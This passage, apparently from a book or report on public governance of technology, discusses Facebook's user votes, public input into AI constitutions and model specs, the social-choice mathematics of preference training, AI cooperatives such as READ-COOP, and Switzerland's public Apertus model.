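That April, users could vote for either the existing documents or new ones. The result would count only if 30% of Facebook's roughly 200 million users voted. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* reported that 0.32% took part, or about 640,000 people. About three quarters of them chose the new documents. Facebook then waived the threshold and accepted the result.

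The old and new documents overlapped so much that the newspaper estimated it took an hour to work out the differences. At that rate, the 60 million voters Facebook had asked for would together have spent about 30,000 years of full-time work comparing them.

The second vote, in June 2012, was on changes that would, among other things, let Facebook keep some advertising data for longer than 180 days. Only 342,632 of about 900 million users voted, and 87% of them opposed the changes. Facebook adopted the changes within hours. Silicon Republic complained in *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) that users had only a week to vote and that Facebook had not emailed them about it.

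Facebook did send emails before the third vote, in December 2012. The proposed changes would let it share more data with affiliated companies and would also end the votes themselves. Schrage, the company's vice president for communications, reported in *Our Site Governance Vote* that 668,872 people voted and 589,141 of them, or 88%, wanted to keep the existing documents. Because turnout was less than 0.07% of more than a billion users, the result was only advisory, and Facebook adopted the changes.

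The emails and heavy press coverage may have helped double the number of votes, but turnout was still tiny, so poor publicity was not the main problem. Facebook accepted the one result that agreed with its proposal and set aside the two that did not. Users' comments had slightly more effect. Schrage credits them, along with talks with regulators, for clearer wording about affiliates and privacy controls.

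### Other thresholds, and a panel of 1,000

| Vote | Turnout | Majority view | Binding at 1%? | Binding at 0.1%? | Binding at 0.05%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 0.32% | For the change | No | Yes | Yes |
| June 2012 | 0.04% | Against | No | No | No |
| December 2012 | 0.07% | Against | No | No | Yes |

The December vote needed 300 million voters to reach the 30% threshold, about 450 times as many as took part. Even a 1% threshold would have required 10 million. With a 0.05% threshold the users would have won, but one user in 2,000 could have decided for everybody, and a well-organised campaign or a rival company might have mobilised that many.

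A turnout threshold also gives some people a reason not to vote. Suppose a company must follow a vote only if more than 300 of its service's 1,000 users take part. So far 180 have voted against a change and 120 for it. Turnout is 300, so the company is still free to make the change. If one more supporter votes, the result becomes binding, and the change she wanted fails by 180 to 121. Social choice theorists, who use mathematics to study how groups combine their preferences, call this a no-show paradox. Bachmann and colleagues propose testing AI systems for it by checking whether anyone gets a worse outcome from stating her preferences.

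A random panel would have avoided the turnout problem. The December voters were volunteers, with 0.06% of users voting against the changes and 0.01% voting for them, so their votes are little evidence of what the rest thought. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p oppose the changes, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), meaning that about 19 in 20 such samples give a result within that margin of the true share. With 1,000 people the margin is at most 3.1 percentage points, whether the service has a million users or a billion. If 88% of such a panel had opposed the changes, Facebook could have been confident that between 86% and 90% of all users opposed them.

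Panel members also have more reason to prepare, since each has one vote in 1,000 rather than one in a billion. If Facebook had paid each member $500 for a weekend of reading and discussion, it would have spent $500,000, or a twentieth of a cent per user.

The main weakness of a panel is that people can decline to join. If 10,000 people are invited and 1,000 accept, the panel again consists of volunteers. Organisers can correct for differences in age or country, but not easily for volunteers caring more about privacy than other users do. A panel of 1,000 also leaves the rest of a billion users without a vote, and some of them may not accept a decision made by strangers.

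### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried letting the public write a constitution like the one Anthropic uses to train Claude. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the country's adult population, who contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers merged similar statements and kept those with support across groups with different opinions.

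About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's put more stress on impartiality and on making answers accessible to disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine characteristics, such as age and religion.

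The experiment is fairly good evidence that ordinary people can write workable principles, but Anthropic did not turn the public's model into a product. According to its documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution, though participants had no right to demand that it adopt any.

### OpenAI's survey

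OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and less on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec itself matches people's views. OpenAI concedes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec, so it may have ranked answers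 partly by what people tend to like.

Next, researchers and a reasoning model separately looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes to the Spec. Researchers can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings, but they sometimes noticed more. In one conversation, they saw that participants would want the chatbot to pick up an indirect hint of suicide, which the automated method missed.

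OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the drafts for the next version of the Spec, deferred others, and refused the rest on principle or because they were impractical. Proposals to change the Spec's higher-ranking rules were less likely to succeed.

Much of OpenAI's caution came from two subjects, erotica and politics. Participants had judged erotica without having to consider children's safety, and political answers one at a time, without considering what could happen if somebody used a chatbot to persuade millions of people. These are fair reasons not to treat a survey as binding. But OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so it never learned whether hearing the objections would have changed their minds.

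### The CoVal dataset

In January 2026 OpenAI published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of the reasons behind people's preferences. Survey participants rated criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this") and wrote some of the criteria themselves. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria for each prompt.

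One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Some participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection, while others wanted a neutral tone without scolding. The shorter version omits both criteria, although nobody had settled the disagreement. Its criteria are that the chatbot should warn him about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women leaders and not encourage advertising for men only. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

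The full version favours criteria that came with the prompt over those that participants added. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give one of the prompt's criteria an average rating of 8, its weight is 8 × 2 = 16. A criterion that a participant added can weigh at most 10, because nobody else saw or rated it.

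To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores matched the group's overall ranking in about 75% of comparisons. They therefore predict a group's preferences better than one person's. Because the data is public, outsiders can try other ways of combining it and see whose views gain or lose influence.

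### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, says the company is investing in collective alignment and similar ways of gathering public feedback. On October 29, OpenAI announced a reorganised Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

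It is unclear whether public input shaped this version. It may retain wording that OpenAI adopted after the 2025 survey, but an outsider would need a record linking each change to its source to confirm this. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published the new Spec and then asked the public where they disagreed with it. People can influence the next version by responding, but they are commenting on a text that is already in force.

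Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new versions of OpenAI's Model Spec and finds them similar in philosophy. Users can still override many of the lower-ranking rules in their own chats, while the highest-ranking rules come only from the Spec. The revision removed sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious, and Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treated these as matters of style. OpenAI did not need a user panel's approval to remove them, though a panel might have given it. According to the company's own account, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers.

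Anthropic, Google and Meta do not seem to have published a comparable exercise in 2026 that shows both what the public asked for and how the company responded.

### How training combines people's views

Developers combine many people's preferences whenever they train a chatbot on human feedback, even without a survey. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this "the hidden ballot in the loss function". The loss function is the formula that training tries to minimise.

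In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. It then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. The usual formula for the prediction is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half of their comparisons, and an answer one point ahead should win 73%.

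Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, if the developer has unlimited comparisons and the model can give any answer any score. Under these conditions, each answer's average predicted win rate at the best fit equals its actual average win rate. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted rate, the scores rank answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative, as the Borda count does. Real training has limited data and only approximates this ranking.

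Suppose there are 100 users and a woman who tells a chatbot she is leaving her job to open a bakery. The chatbot could encourage her warmly, give a balanced answer, or tell her bluntly how often bakeries fail.

| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 users | Warm | Balanced | Blunt |
| 30 users | Balanced | Blunt | Warm |
| 19 users | Blunt | Balanced | Warm |

With three answers, the Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third:

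- Warm gets 51 × 2 = 102 points.
- Balanced gets 51 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 19 × 1 = 130 points.
- Blunt gets 30 × 1 + 19 × 2 = 68 points.

The balanced answer wins, although a majority rank the warm one first. Nobody ranks the balanced answer last, while 49 people rank the warm one last. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule favours such compromises, and that critics think it rewards bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

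A technical choice can reverse the result. Many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority verdict, discarding the margin. An engineer may do this to clean up the data, but it also changes the voting rule. The warm answer now comes first because it beats each of the other two by 51 to 49.

Adding another answer can also reverse the result. Suppose we add a second warm answer, a paraphrase that everyone ranks just below the first. With four answers, a first place earns three points. The original warm answer now gets 51 × 3 + 49 × 1 = 202 points, and the balanced one gets 51 × 1 + 30 × 3 + 19 × 2 = 179. The warm answer wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this problem is likely to arise in practice. Whoever selects the answers people compare can therefore influence the outcome, even by accident.

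### Why no rule is neutral

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the formula cannot remove every problem of this sort. When there are at least three options, a method for turning any set of individual rankings into one group ranking cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
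- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

The bakery example breaks the second condition, because a paraphrase changed the order of the warm and balanced answers. Comparing options two at a time by majority vote avoids that problem but can produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. With three equal groups, two thirds can prefer warm to balanced, two thirds balanced to blunt, and two thirds blunt to warm.

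Arrow's result means that a company cannot calculate "what users want" without choosing a rule for combining their preferences. The company should publish that rule before it sees the results, because otherwise it could try several and keep the one that gives the answer it prefers. Collective decisions can still be useful, since elections work well enough under imperfect rules.

When a panel has to choose a number, such as how many days' notice to give before withdrawing a model, Bachmann and colleagues suggest methods based on the median, the middle value. If five members want 15, 30, 60, 90 and 365 days, the average is 112 and the median is 60. The member who wants 365 days could raise the average by asking for 10,000, but the median would stay at 60.

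*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which standard training on feedback gave minority groups less weight. One remedy is proportionality, under which a group with 19% of the users should get its way on at least 19 out of 100 decisions. For tone, letting each user choose her own setting is simpler, because users then have to agree only on the default.

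### Legitimacy without power

Critics argue that exercises like these make a company look democratic while it still makes every decision. Elmqvist and colleagues review several versions of this charge. Sloane and colleagues warned in 2022 of "participation washing", in which organisers take people's time and knowledge without giving them any power. Delgado and colleagues found in 2023 that most participation in AI projects came after developers had settled the main features of the design. Corbett and colleagues used a well-known scale of citizen participation that runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. They found that most projects only informed or consulted people.

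OpenAI's survey fits this description. The company chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to accept. It acknowledges that a process with many automated steps may not be legitimate enough because people find such steps hard to follow. Judged by the five questions for any proposal, the survey falls short because its results do not bind OpenAI and because OpenAI sets the agenda. It does better on information because the data is public.

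The charge goes too far if it means that nothing changed. Anthropic added a principle, and OpenAI changed its Spec. The test models in 2023 also behaved measurably differently, which is stronger evidence than a change of wording. For OpenAI, the only evidence is the change to the document, and the company admitted in October 2026 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. A fair test of the survey would compare a model's answers to the disputed prompts before and after the changes. In the same month as the survey, users who threatened to cancel their subscriptions got GPT-4o back within days. Consultation seems to work best where the company has no strong view of its own.

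A firm can also have good reasons to keep the final decision, since participants may approve uses that harm people who had no say. A non-binding exercise at least lets the firm learn what people want at little risk. It becomes misleading when the firm describes advice as control, or claims public approval for a decision the public never saw.

### What a binding version would need

Suppose a chatbot company promised to let a random panel of 1,000 users decide some of its model's default behaviour. The promise would have to be in a document that managers cannot change on their own, such as the company's charter or an agreement with a regulator, rather than in the terms of service.

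The document would list the decisions the panel controls. The panel would set defaults for tone and memory, for example, but not decide whether the system helps with weapons or fraud. To set defaults on politics, it would need seats for people who do not use the chatbot. It should be able to add its own questions, perhaps when 10,000 users sign a petition. Its members would need pay for their time, access to the company's data and advisers the company did not pick. Above all, the company should not do what Facebook did and write both options on the ballot.

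Someone must then check that the model follows the panel's decisions. OpenAI tests its models on prompts for each part of the Spec, and a second model grades the responses using short notes on what counts as compliance. An independent laboratory could test for compliance with the panel's decisions in the same way, using prompts the company has not seen. If the model followed a new rule on 360 of 400 prompts, its true compliance rate on similar prompts would be about 90%, give or take three percentage points. The agreement would have to set the required compliance rate, the deadline for reaching it, and what the company must pay or undo if it fails.

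The company would also need a way to act in an emergency. If a default the panel had chosen turned out to encourage self-harm, the company should be able to suspend it at once. It would have to publish its reasons, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless the panel agreed to it. Ending the whole arrangement should require a year's notice and a vote of the panel. Managers could still persuade the panel to give up its powers, but they could not treat a low turnout as consent.

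## Running AI services as cooperatives

A user panel has only the powers that a firm's owners give it. In a cooperative, the people who use a service or work for it own the firm, elect its board and decide what happens to any profit. They also take on the risks and work of ownership, which are worthwhile only for some groups and some services.

### Which group should own a firm

Henry Hansmann, a professor at Yale Law School, set out a way to compare possible owners in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). Any group that deals with a firm, such as its customers, workers or investors, could own it, and the other groups would then deal with it by contract. He views an ordinary company as a cooperative of people who supply capital.

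The costs of contracting are what a group loses by dealing with a firm it does not own. A firm with few rivals can overcharge. A firm can also exploit what customers don't know, or raise its prices once they are locked in, meaning they have invested in its system and would find it costly to leave. Early in the 20th century, American farmers could not easily tell what was in a bag of fertiliser, and sellers took advantage of this, so farmers set up cooperatives to make their own. Antidismal's *the ownership of firms* (2018), a blog post on the book, adds that customers bargaining with a firm have reason to hide what they want, so its managers may offer them the wrong terms. Investors face similar risks, since a firm that ran entirely on long-term loans could gamble with the lenders' money.

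The costs of ownership include the risk of losing money, the work of supervising managers, and the trouble of reaching decisions when owners disagree. In Hansmann's theory, the best owner is the group with the lowest sum of its own costs of ownership and everybody's costs of contracting.

Suppose a firm makes software for archives. The figures below are invented, in thousands of euros a year.

| Owners | Cost of ownership | Archives' contracting costs | Investors' contracting costs | Staff's contracting costs | Total |
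|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 10 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Archives | 30 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 65 |
| Staff | 25 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 105 |

The archives are worse than investors at running a firm, but they should own this one because they have so much to lose if investors own it. If rivals appeared and an archive could switch to their software in a week, the archives' costs under investor ownership might fall from 60 to 20. The total for investor ownership would then be 40, and investors would be the better owners. Hansmann sees a similar change in stock exchanges, which brokers used to own together. Many exchanges passed to investors after new technology gave brokers other places to trade.

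### Predictions for three services

Most customers of a general chatbot can try a rival within minutes, so their contracting costs are fairly low. Their costs of ownership would be huge, because hundreds of millions of people who have different wishes and little money at stake would have to supervise managers who spend billions on chips. The theory therefore predicts investor ownership, though less firmly where customers can't see what the firm is doing, for example with their conversations.

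An archive may spend months correcting transcriptions to teach software one clerk's handwriting, and it loses that work if the trained model stays on the supplier's servers. Customer ownership of this kind of specialist tool has a good chance of working because the customers are fairly few, want similar things and can judge the results.

In a ride service, drivers have to buy or lease a car before they earn anything, and in most American cities two companies set their pay. Passengers can just open another app. The theory therefore suggests that drivers would make better owners than passengers. Whether drivers would also be better owners than investors depends on how much capital the service needs and how well full-time and part-time drivers agree.

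Hansmann's sum leaves out people who have no dealings with the firm, such as a tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software. In *The foundations of the “public organisation”*, Sacchetti and Borzaga (2020) build on the theory and argue that several groups may need to share control of a firm that imposes high costs on outsiders.

### Transkribus

Transkribus turns images of historical documents into text. An archivist uploads scans, such as 17th-century court records, and a model transcribes each line. She corrects its mistakes and can use the corrections to train her own model. Researchers developed the software in two European projects between 2013 and 2019, with €10.6 million of public money. When the grants ended, they and their partners founded a cooperative in Innsbruck, Austria, called READ-COOP, to keep the software running.

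Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of READ-COOP, the cooperative that runs Transkribus, in *The artificial intelligence cooperative*, although most of them sat on its board. In October 2024 it had 227 members and 235,000 registered users. It now has more than 250 members in over 35 countries, according to READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past*. Transkribus' *Read Old Dutch Handwriting with AI* reports more than 500,000 users and more than 200 million pages processed. That is about 2,000 users for every member, though some members are universities and archives with many users of their own.

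An individual joins the cooperative by buying one share for €250, which carries one vote, and pays €62.50 a year. An institution pays €250 a year and gets one vote for every four shares it buys, up to five votes for 20 shares (€5,000). It can buy more shares, but they carry no extra votes. The cooperative reinvests all its profits.

Membership fees pay for very little of this. At those rates, READ-COOP's members in October 2024 would have paid about €38,000 a year in total, less than the cost of one programmer, and it employed the equivalent of 21 full-time staff. Its main income comes from customers, who subscribe or buy credits to process pages, and from large contracts. Early contracts included work for the national archives of the Netherlands and Finland.

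The same income pays for computing. The University of Innsbruck supplied storage and processors at first, but the cooperative has since moved entirely off the university's systems. Wages are a much larger expense. They took 85% of turnover until a small staff cut in early 2024 and 70% afterwards, which left 30% for computing and everything else. The cooperative has also cut the monthly allowance on free accounts from 100 credits in January 2024 to 50 now, and people with only a free account had no vote on the change.

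READ-COOP's survival fits the theory's prediction, but it isn't a clean test, because public money had already paid for the riskiest years of development. Transkribus was also the first service to offer handwriting recognition to people who could not set up the software themselves, and being first would have helped an ordinary company too.

Ownership has not removed lock-in either. Users can export their documents and transcriptions, but not the models they train. In a review published with the paper by Terras and colleagues, Thibault Clérice of the French research institute Inria compares READ-COOP with OpenAI because both improve their models with users' data, sell access to the results and keep the models closed. He adds that Transkribus's terms of service allowed users to export models they had trained until 2024, when the clause disappeared, apparently without notice. He believes the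 export option had never worked. Clérice helped to develop a rival tool. The cooperative argues that if it opened its models, a large AI company could copy them and destroy the business that supports them.

Clérice also points to Teklia, an ordinary company that publishes its tools and models. An archive worried about future prices can therefore protect itself by owning part of its supplier or by choosing one whose software it can take with it if it leaves. Choosing such a supplier is less work, but part-ownership gives the archive a say in what the supplier builds next. READ-COOP, for example, tests designs for new features on members before programming them.

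The case for customer ownership would be weaker if customers could leave more easily, as in the invented figures, and general chatbots may make leaving easier as they get better at reading old handwriting. READ-COOP has responded with a better specialist model. Prokop (2026) reports in *Introducing Text Titan II* that the cooperative's new model makes about 47% fewer character errors than its predecessor on 2,016 pages chosen to resemble users' documents. This is a large improvement over READ-COOP's own earlier model, but it does not show whether an archive would now do as well with a general chatbot.

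### The Drivers Cooperative

The Drivers Cooperative began offering rides in New York in May 2021. Each driver who joined received one share and one vote. Axios reported at the time that the cooperative kept 15% of each fare, compared with roughly 20% at Uber and Lyft, and had raised only about $300,000, mostly as loans.

In *Materialization*, co-founder Erik Forman reports that over five years the cooperative completed more than 300,000 trips, recruited more than 12,000 drivers and took in over $12 million, about 85% of which went to drivers. He describes it as narrowly profitable but doesn't give accounts. In the cooperative's first year, when it was providing around 700 rides a day, Harvard law student Kelsey MacKinnon estimated that it needed about 1,400 a day, or 0.2% of the city's market, to break even.

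Forman's total of 300,000 trips over five years averages about 164 a day, so the cooperative did not grow to meet that target. At the early figure of 700 a day, it would have passed 300,000 in 14 months, so either that figure was a brief peak or ridership later fell a long way. The cooperative can still be profitable because it changed its business. Democracy at Work, which promotes worker ownership, reports that the cooperative now specialises in journeys for disabled people and medical patients, with guaranteed pay of $30 an hour on some contracts. Forman's figures imply average revenue of $40 a trip, compared with about $27 across the city's ride industry.

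The 15% that did not go to drivers amounts to $1.8 million, or $360,000 a year for the app, the staff and all other costs. Drivers received an average of $850 each over the five years, for 25 trips, so most members could not have lived on the work. Some drivers no doubt earned far more, but thousands must have signed up and hardly driven. They may well have kept driving for Uber because that was where the passengers were.

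Drivers have run a ride service for five years, as Hansmann's theory suggests they could, and they pay themselves a larger share of the fare. But the theory compares owners of a firm that already has customers, and does not explain how a new firm takes passengers from two apps that almost everyone has installed.

Passengers, who are also end users of the app, own none of it. If the drivers voted to raise fares or stop serving a distant neighbourhood, a passenger could complain or go elsewhere, just as she could with Uber. A disabled passenger whose transport agency chose the cooperative for her might not be able to leave. Worker ownership moves power away from investors, but passengers would also need seats on the board to share in that power.

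### CoopCycle, and two failures

CoopCycle began in Paris in 2017, after the delivery company Take Eat Easy went bankrupt and left its couriers unpaid. It is now a federation of more than 70 delivery cooperatives in at least 12 countries. The cooperatives share software for taking and dispatching orders, and each runs it on its own servers. The code is public, but its licence allows only worker-owned businesses to use it commercially.

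The licence lets small cooperatives share the cost of programming without helping their largest competitors. It does not stop those competitors from writing better software themselves. It also gives restaurants and diners no rights over the service, and because it excludes other firms, the software is not open source in the usual sense. CoopCycle has deliberately left out customer ratings, surge pricing and any algorithm that decides who rides, so its members have avoided much of the automation that couriers elsewhere have challenged in court.

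Shared ideals are not enough to keep a delivery business solvent. K'Liveo, a bicycle delivery collective in the French city of Angers, went into liquidation in April 2025. The remaining workers bought its equipment at auction and started again as Les Rayonneurs. They were voting to become a worker-owned cooperative only in February 2026, so K'Liveo was a failed collective but not strictly a failed cooperative. A clearer example of a failed cooperative is Driver's Seat, the drivers' data cooperative, which stopped operating independently in 2024, probably for lack of money.

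Terras and colleagues cite research in which 80% of cooperatives survived their first five years, compared with 44% of companies generally. This is weak evidence about AI services, because most cooperatives are in older trades such as farming, housing and banking, and people who found cooperatives may plan more carefully than other founders.

### Starting a cooperative, and where it can fail

Suppose 150 charities that advise tenants want a service that reads tenancy agreements and flags unlawful terms. They first have to agree on the service and who can be a member. READ-COOP's founders collected letters of intent from institutions before they registered, which showed them how much support they had. The charities then choose a legal form. A European Cooperative Society, the form READ-COOP took, needs at least five founders from more than one EU country and €30,000 in capital. The statutes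 set the price of a share, the number of votes it carries and how the rules can be amended.

The next step is raising money, which is where cooperatives most often get stuck. If each of the 150 charities buys €1,000 of shares, they raise €150,000. Two programmers, a housing lawyer and a manager might cost €300,000 a year, so the share money would last six months. After that, the cooperative would need about €2,000 a year from each charity, a large customer such as a city council, or a grant.

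Cooperatives have trouble raising venture capital because investors usually expect votes and a share of the profits. MacKinnon describes a compromise in California, where worker cooperatives can accept outside investors who vote only on major matters such as mergers and whose returns are capped at 15% of profits. The cap can make the offer unattractive, because a cooperative would need to earn $533,000 a year in profit to pay an investor 8% a year on $1 million.

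Limited gains may put investors off more than losing control does. People bought Anthropic's shares knowing that they would have almost no influence, because they hoped the shares would rise in value. Members of READ-COOP can sell their shares only at the original price, so an investor has neither power nor the prospect of a large gain. The same rule protects users, since no one can get rich by selling the cooperative to a bigger company. Terras and colleagues write that a sale would need every co-owner's agreement. They accept the drawback that no investor can rescue the cooperative if it runs out of money, and it would have to ask its members for more.

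Computing need not be a major expense for a service that only runs an existing model. If the charities check 300,000 agreements a year, each with 10,000 word fragments to read and 1,000 to write, a hosted open model at €1 per million fragments read and €3 per million written would cost about €3,900 a year. Even at ten times that price, the bill would be small compared with wages. Computing becomes a serious obstacle for a cooperative that wants to train a large general model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

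Members may also stop taking part. At READ-COOP's annual meeting in 2020, 34 of 55 members (62%) were present or sent a proxy. In 2025, 75 of 255 (29%) did. With one vote each, 38 members could then have decided a matter for all 255. Turnout was still far higher than in Facebook's votes, and higher than at many cooperatives. Terras and colleagues cite a finding that at many cooperatives 95% of members or more take no part in governance. Members who have paid €250 and depend on the service for their work have more reason to turn up than somebody with a free account.

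When members don't take part in running a cooperative, its managers can stop acting as the members want. The managers know the business better, write the proposals and may come to care more about growth than about the members' needs. In a 2023 survey of READ-COOP's members, one asked whether the cooperative gave priority to national archives or to small museums and private users, and another asked how many staff worked in sales rather than development. Only 34 members replied, mostly early and committed ones, so the survey cannot show how common such doubts were.

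READ-COOP's safeguards include director terms of at most three years, a yearly independent audit, and monthly online meetings where managers answer questions. At least two directors must be employees, which gives staff a voice but means those directors partly supervise themselves. The charities could go further and require a members' vote on any change to prices or to the terms for leaving. Such a rule would have made the removal of READ-COOP's export clause visible to members.

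### Owning the service but renting the model

A cooperative that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic owns only the top layer of its service. The table shows what the charities would control under each arrangement.

| Decision | Renting a closed model | Running an open-weight model | Training their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, design and fees for members | The charities | The charities | The charities |
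| What the model refuses to do | Mostly its developer | The charities, within the limits of the original training | The charities |
| Who sees the tenancy agreements | The charities and the developer, as their contract allows | The charities, and the host if they rent servers | The charities, and the host if they rent servers |
| Cost of running the model | The developer sets the price | Hosts compete, or the charities buy hardware | The charities pay for hardware and training |
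| Withdrawal of the model | The developer | The charities | The charities |

Even in the weakest position, the charities could stop anyone from putting advertisements in their service or selling it to a landlords' association. But they would have no vote over the developer's decisions, so if it withdrew the model or doubled the price, they could only decide how to respond. They could switch to another developer's model more easily if they kept their own collection of, say, 500 agreements that lawyers had already checked. They could then test a replacement in a day to see whether it missed more unlawful terms.

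READ-COOP trains its own models. Terras and colleagues searched for a year and found no other cooperative that openly develops and hosts an AI platform for others to use. For its current models, READ-COOP adapted TrOCR, a published design for reading text, and trained it further on pages that people had transcribed by hand. One model for Dutch documents was trained on 18 million words from members, including Amsterdam's city archive and the Dutch national archive. Text Titan II was trained on more than 250 million words, according to Prokop.

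The charities could do something similar by training an open-weight model on agreements their lawyers have marked. Their members hold examples that a general AI company would find hard to collect, and the task is narrow enough for a small model to do well. The charities would need permission to use the tenants' documents. They should also give tenants' organisations a say in the service, because a missed clause would harm the tenant rather than the charity.

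Few groups could pay for the early research themselves. READ-COOP's membership fees would take about 280 years to raise the €10.6 million of public money spent on Transkribus before the cooperative existed. Terras and colleagues therefore want research funders to require grant holders to consider shared ownership when they turn publicly funded software into a business.

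## Building AI systems in public ownership

Public money funded Transkribus while it was a research project, and then a cooperative took over the software. Public bodies can also keep ownership of the systems they fund and run them themselves, as many do with libraries and railways.

### Three tests of how public a system is

Few AI projects are public in every respect. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, judges them by three tests. Public attributes are features such as open access and the ability to work with other systems. Public functions are the social or economic goals a system serves. Public control means the people who run the system answer to the public through democratic institutions. The white paper combines the tests into a six-level scale, and the table places four systems on it.

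| System | Attributes | Functions | Control | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, Meta's toolkit for building models | Anyone may use and change it | Limited | Limited | 1 |
| Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated voice recordings | Anyone may download it | Clear | High | 4 |
| OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI | Fully open | Clear | Weaker, because it relies on commercial computing | 5 |
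| Alia, Spain's family of language models | Open | Clear | High, including over the computers | 6 |

Commercial platforms that share AI tools are at level 2, and public computing centres at level 3.

A system can rate highly on the scale even if the public does not control it. Mozilla and the Allen Institute, for example, are private nonprofits, and voters cannot remove anyone at either of them. A high level shows that much of a system is open and serves the public, but a control inventory is still needed to determine whether the public can overrule the people in charge.

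### How Switzerland built Apertus

Apertus, whose name is Latin for "open", is a family of language models from two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It came out in September 2025, a few months after the white paper, and would belong at level 6 with Alia. The first version came in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Taxpayers paid for most of Apertus. Switzerland's federal universities and research institutes put about 20 million Swiss francs into the Swiss AI Initiative, the wider programme behind it. The programme also received more than 10 million hours of chip time on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. The initiative's home page, *Open weights, open data, open science*, lists Swisscom, a majority state-owned telecoms company, as a strategic partner.

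Training the larger model took three months on 4,096 chips, according to *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a talk by Schlag, one of the project's leaders. That is nearly 9 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $18 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

The training data came mainly from public copies of the web. Website owners can post a machine-readable notice telling AI developers not to collect their content, and the team applied these notices to older copies of the sites as well as new ones. Schlag reports that this removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. The team also removed the personal information it could find. To make the model less likely to reproduce its training data word for word, the training formula skipped some of the words in each passage, so the model was never trained on the whole text.

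These precautions do not fully protect personal data. People can ask the team to delete their data, but the team cannot remove it from copies of the model that others have already downloaded. It updates its filters and leaves the data out of the next release. The model card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, therefore advises everyone who runs Apertus to download new weights every six months, and it notes that the model comes with no output filter. A person whose data slipped through depends on every operator to install the new weights.

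About 40% of the training data is in languages other than English. The data covers more than 1,800 languages, though Schlag claims only that the model can converse in dozens of them.

The Apertus team publishes the model's weights, training code, data sources and intermediate versions, along with the charter that guides its behaviour. The published material is not always clear to outsiders. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), which assesses the official summary of the training data, gave the summary's general information section 48 out of 100 for clarity.

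Version 1.5 followed on July 24, 2026. It can interpret images and sound, and it has an optional mode in which it reasons before answering. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) puts the main training at about 2 million chip-hours, but the project's total allocation was 9 million because later training stages, experiments and tests also need chips. Version 2, which could be up to ten times as large, is due in 2027, though Schlag had hoped for 2026.

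### How good it is

The table gives some of the results that Xu and colleagues report for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus models, Meta's Llama 3.3, Google's Gemma 4 and EuroLLM, which comes from a group of European universities and companies. The scores are percentages, and none of the models used a reasoning mode.

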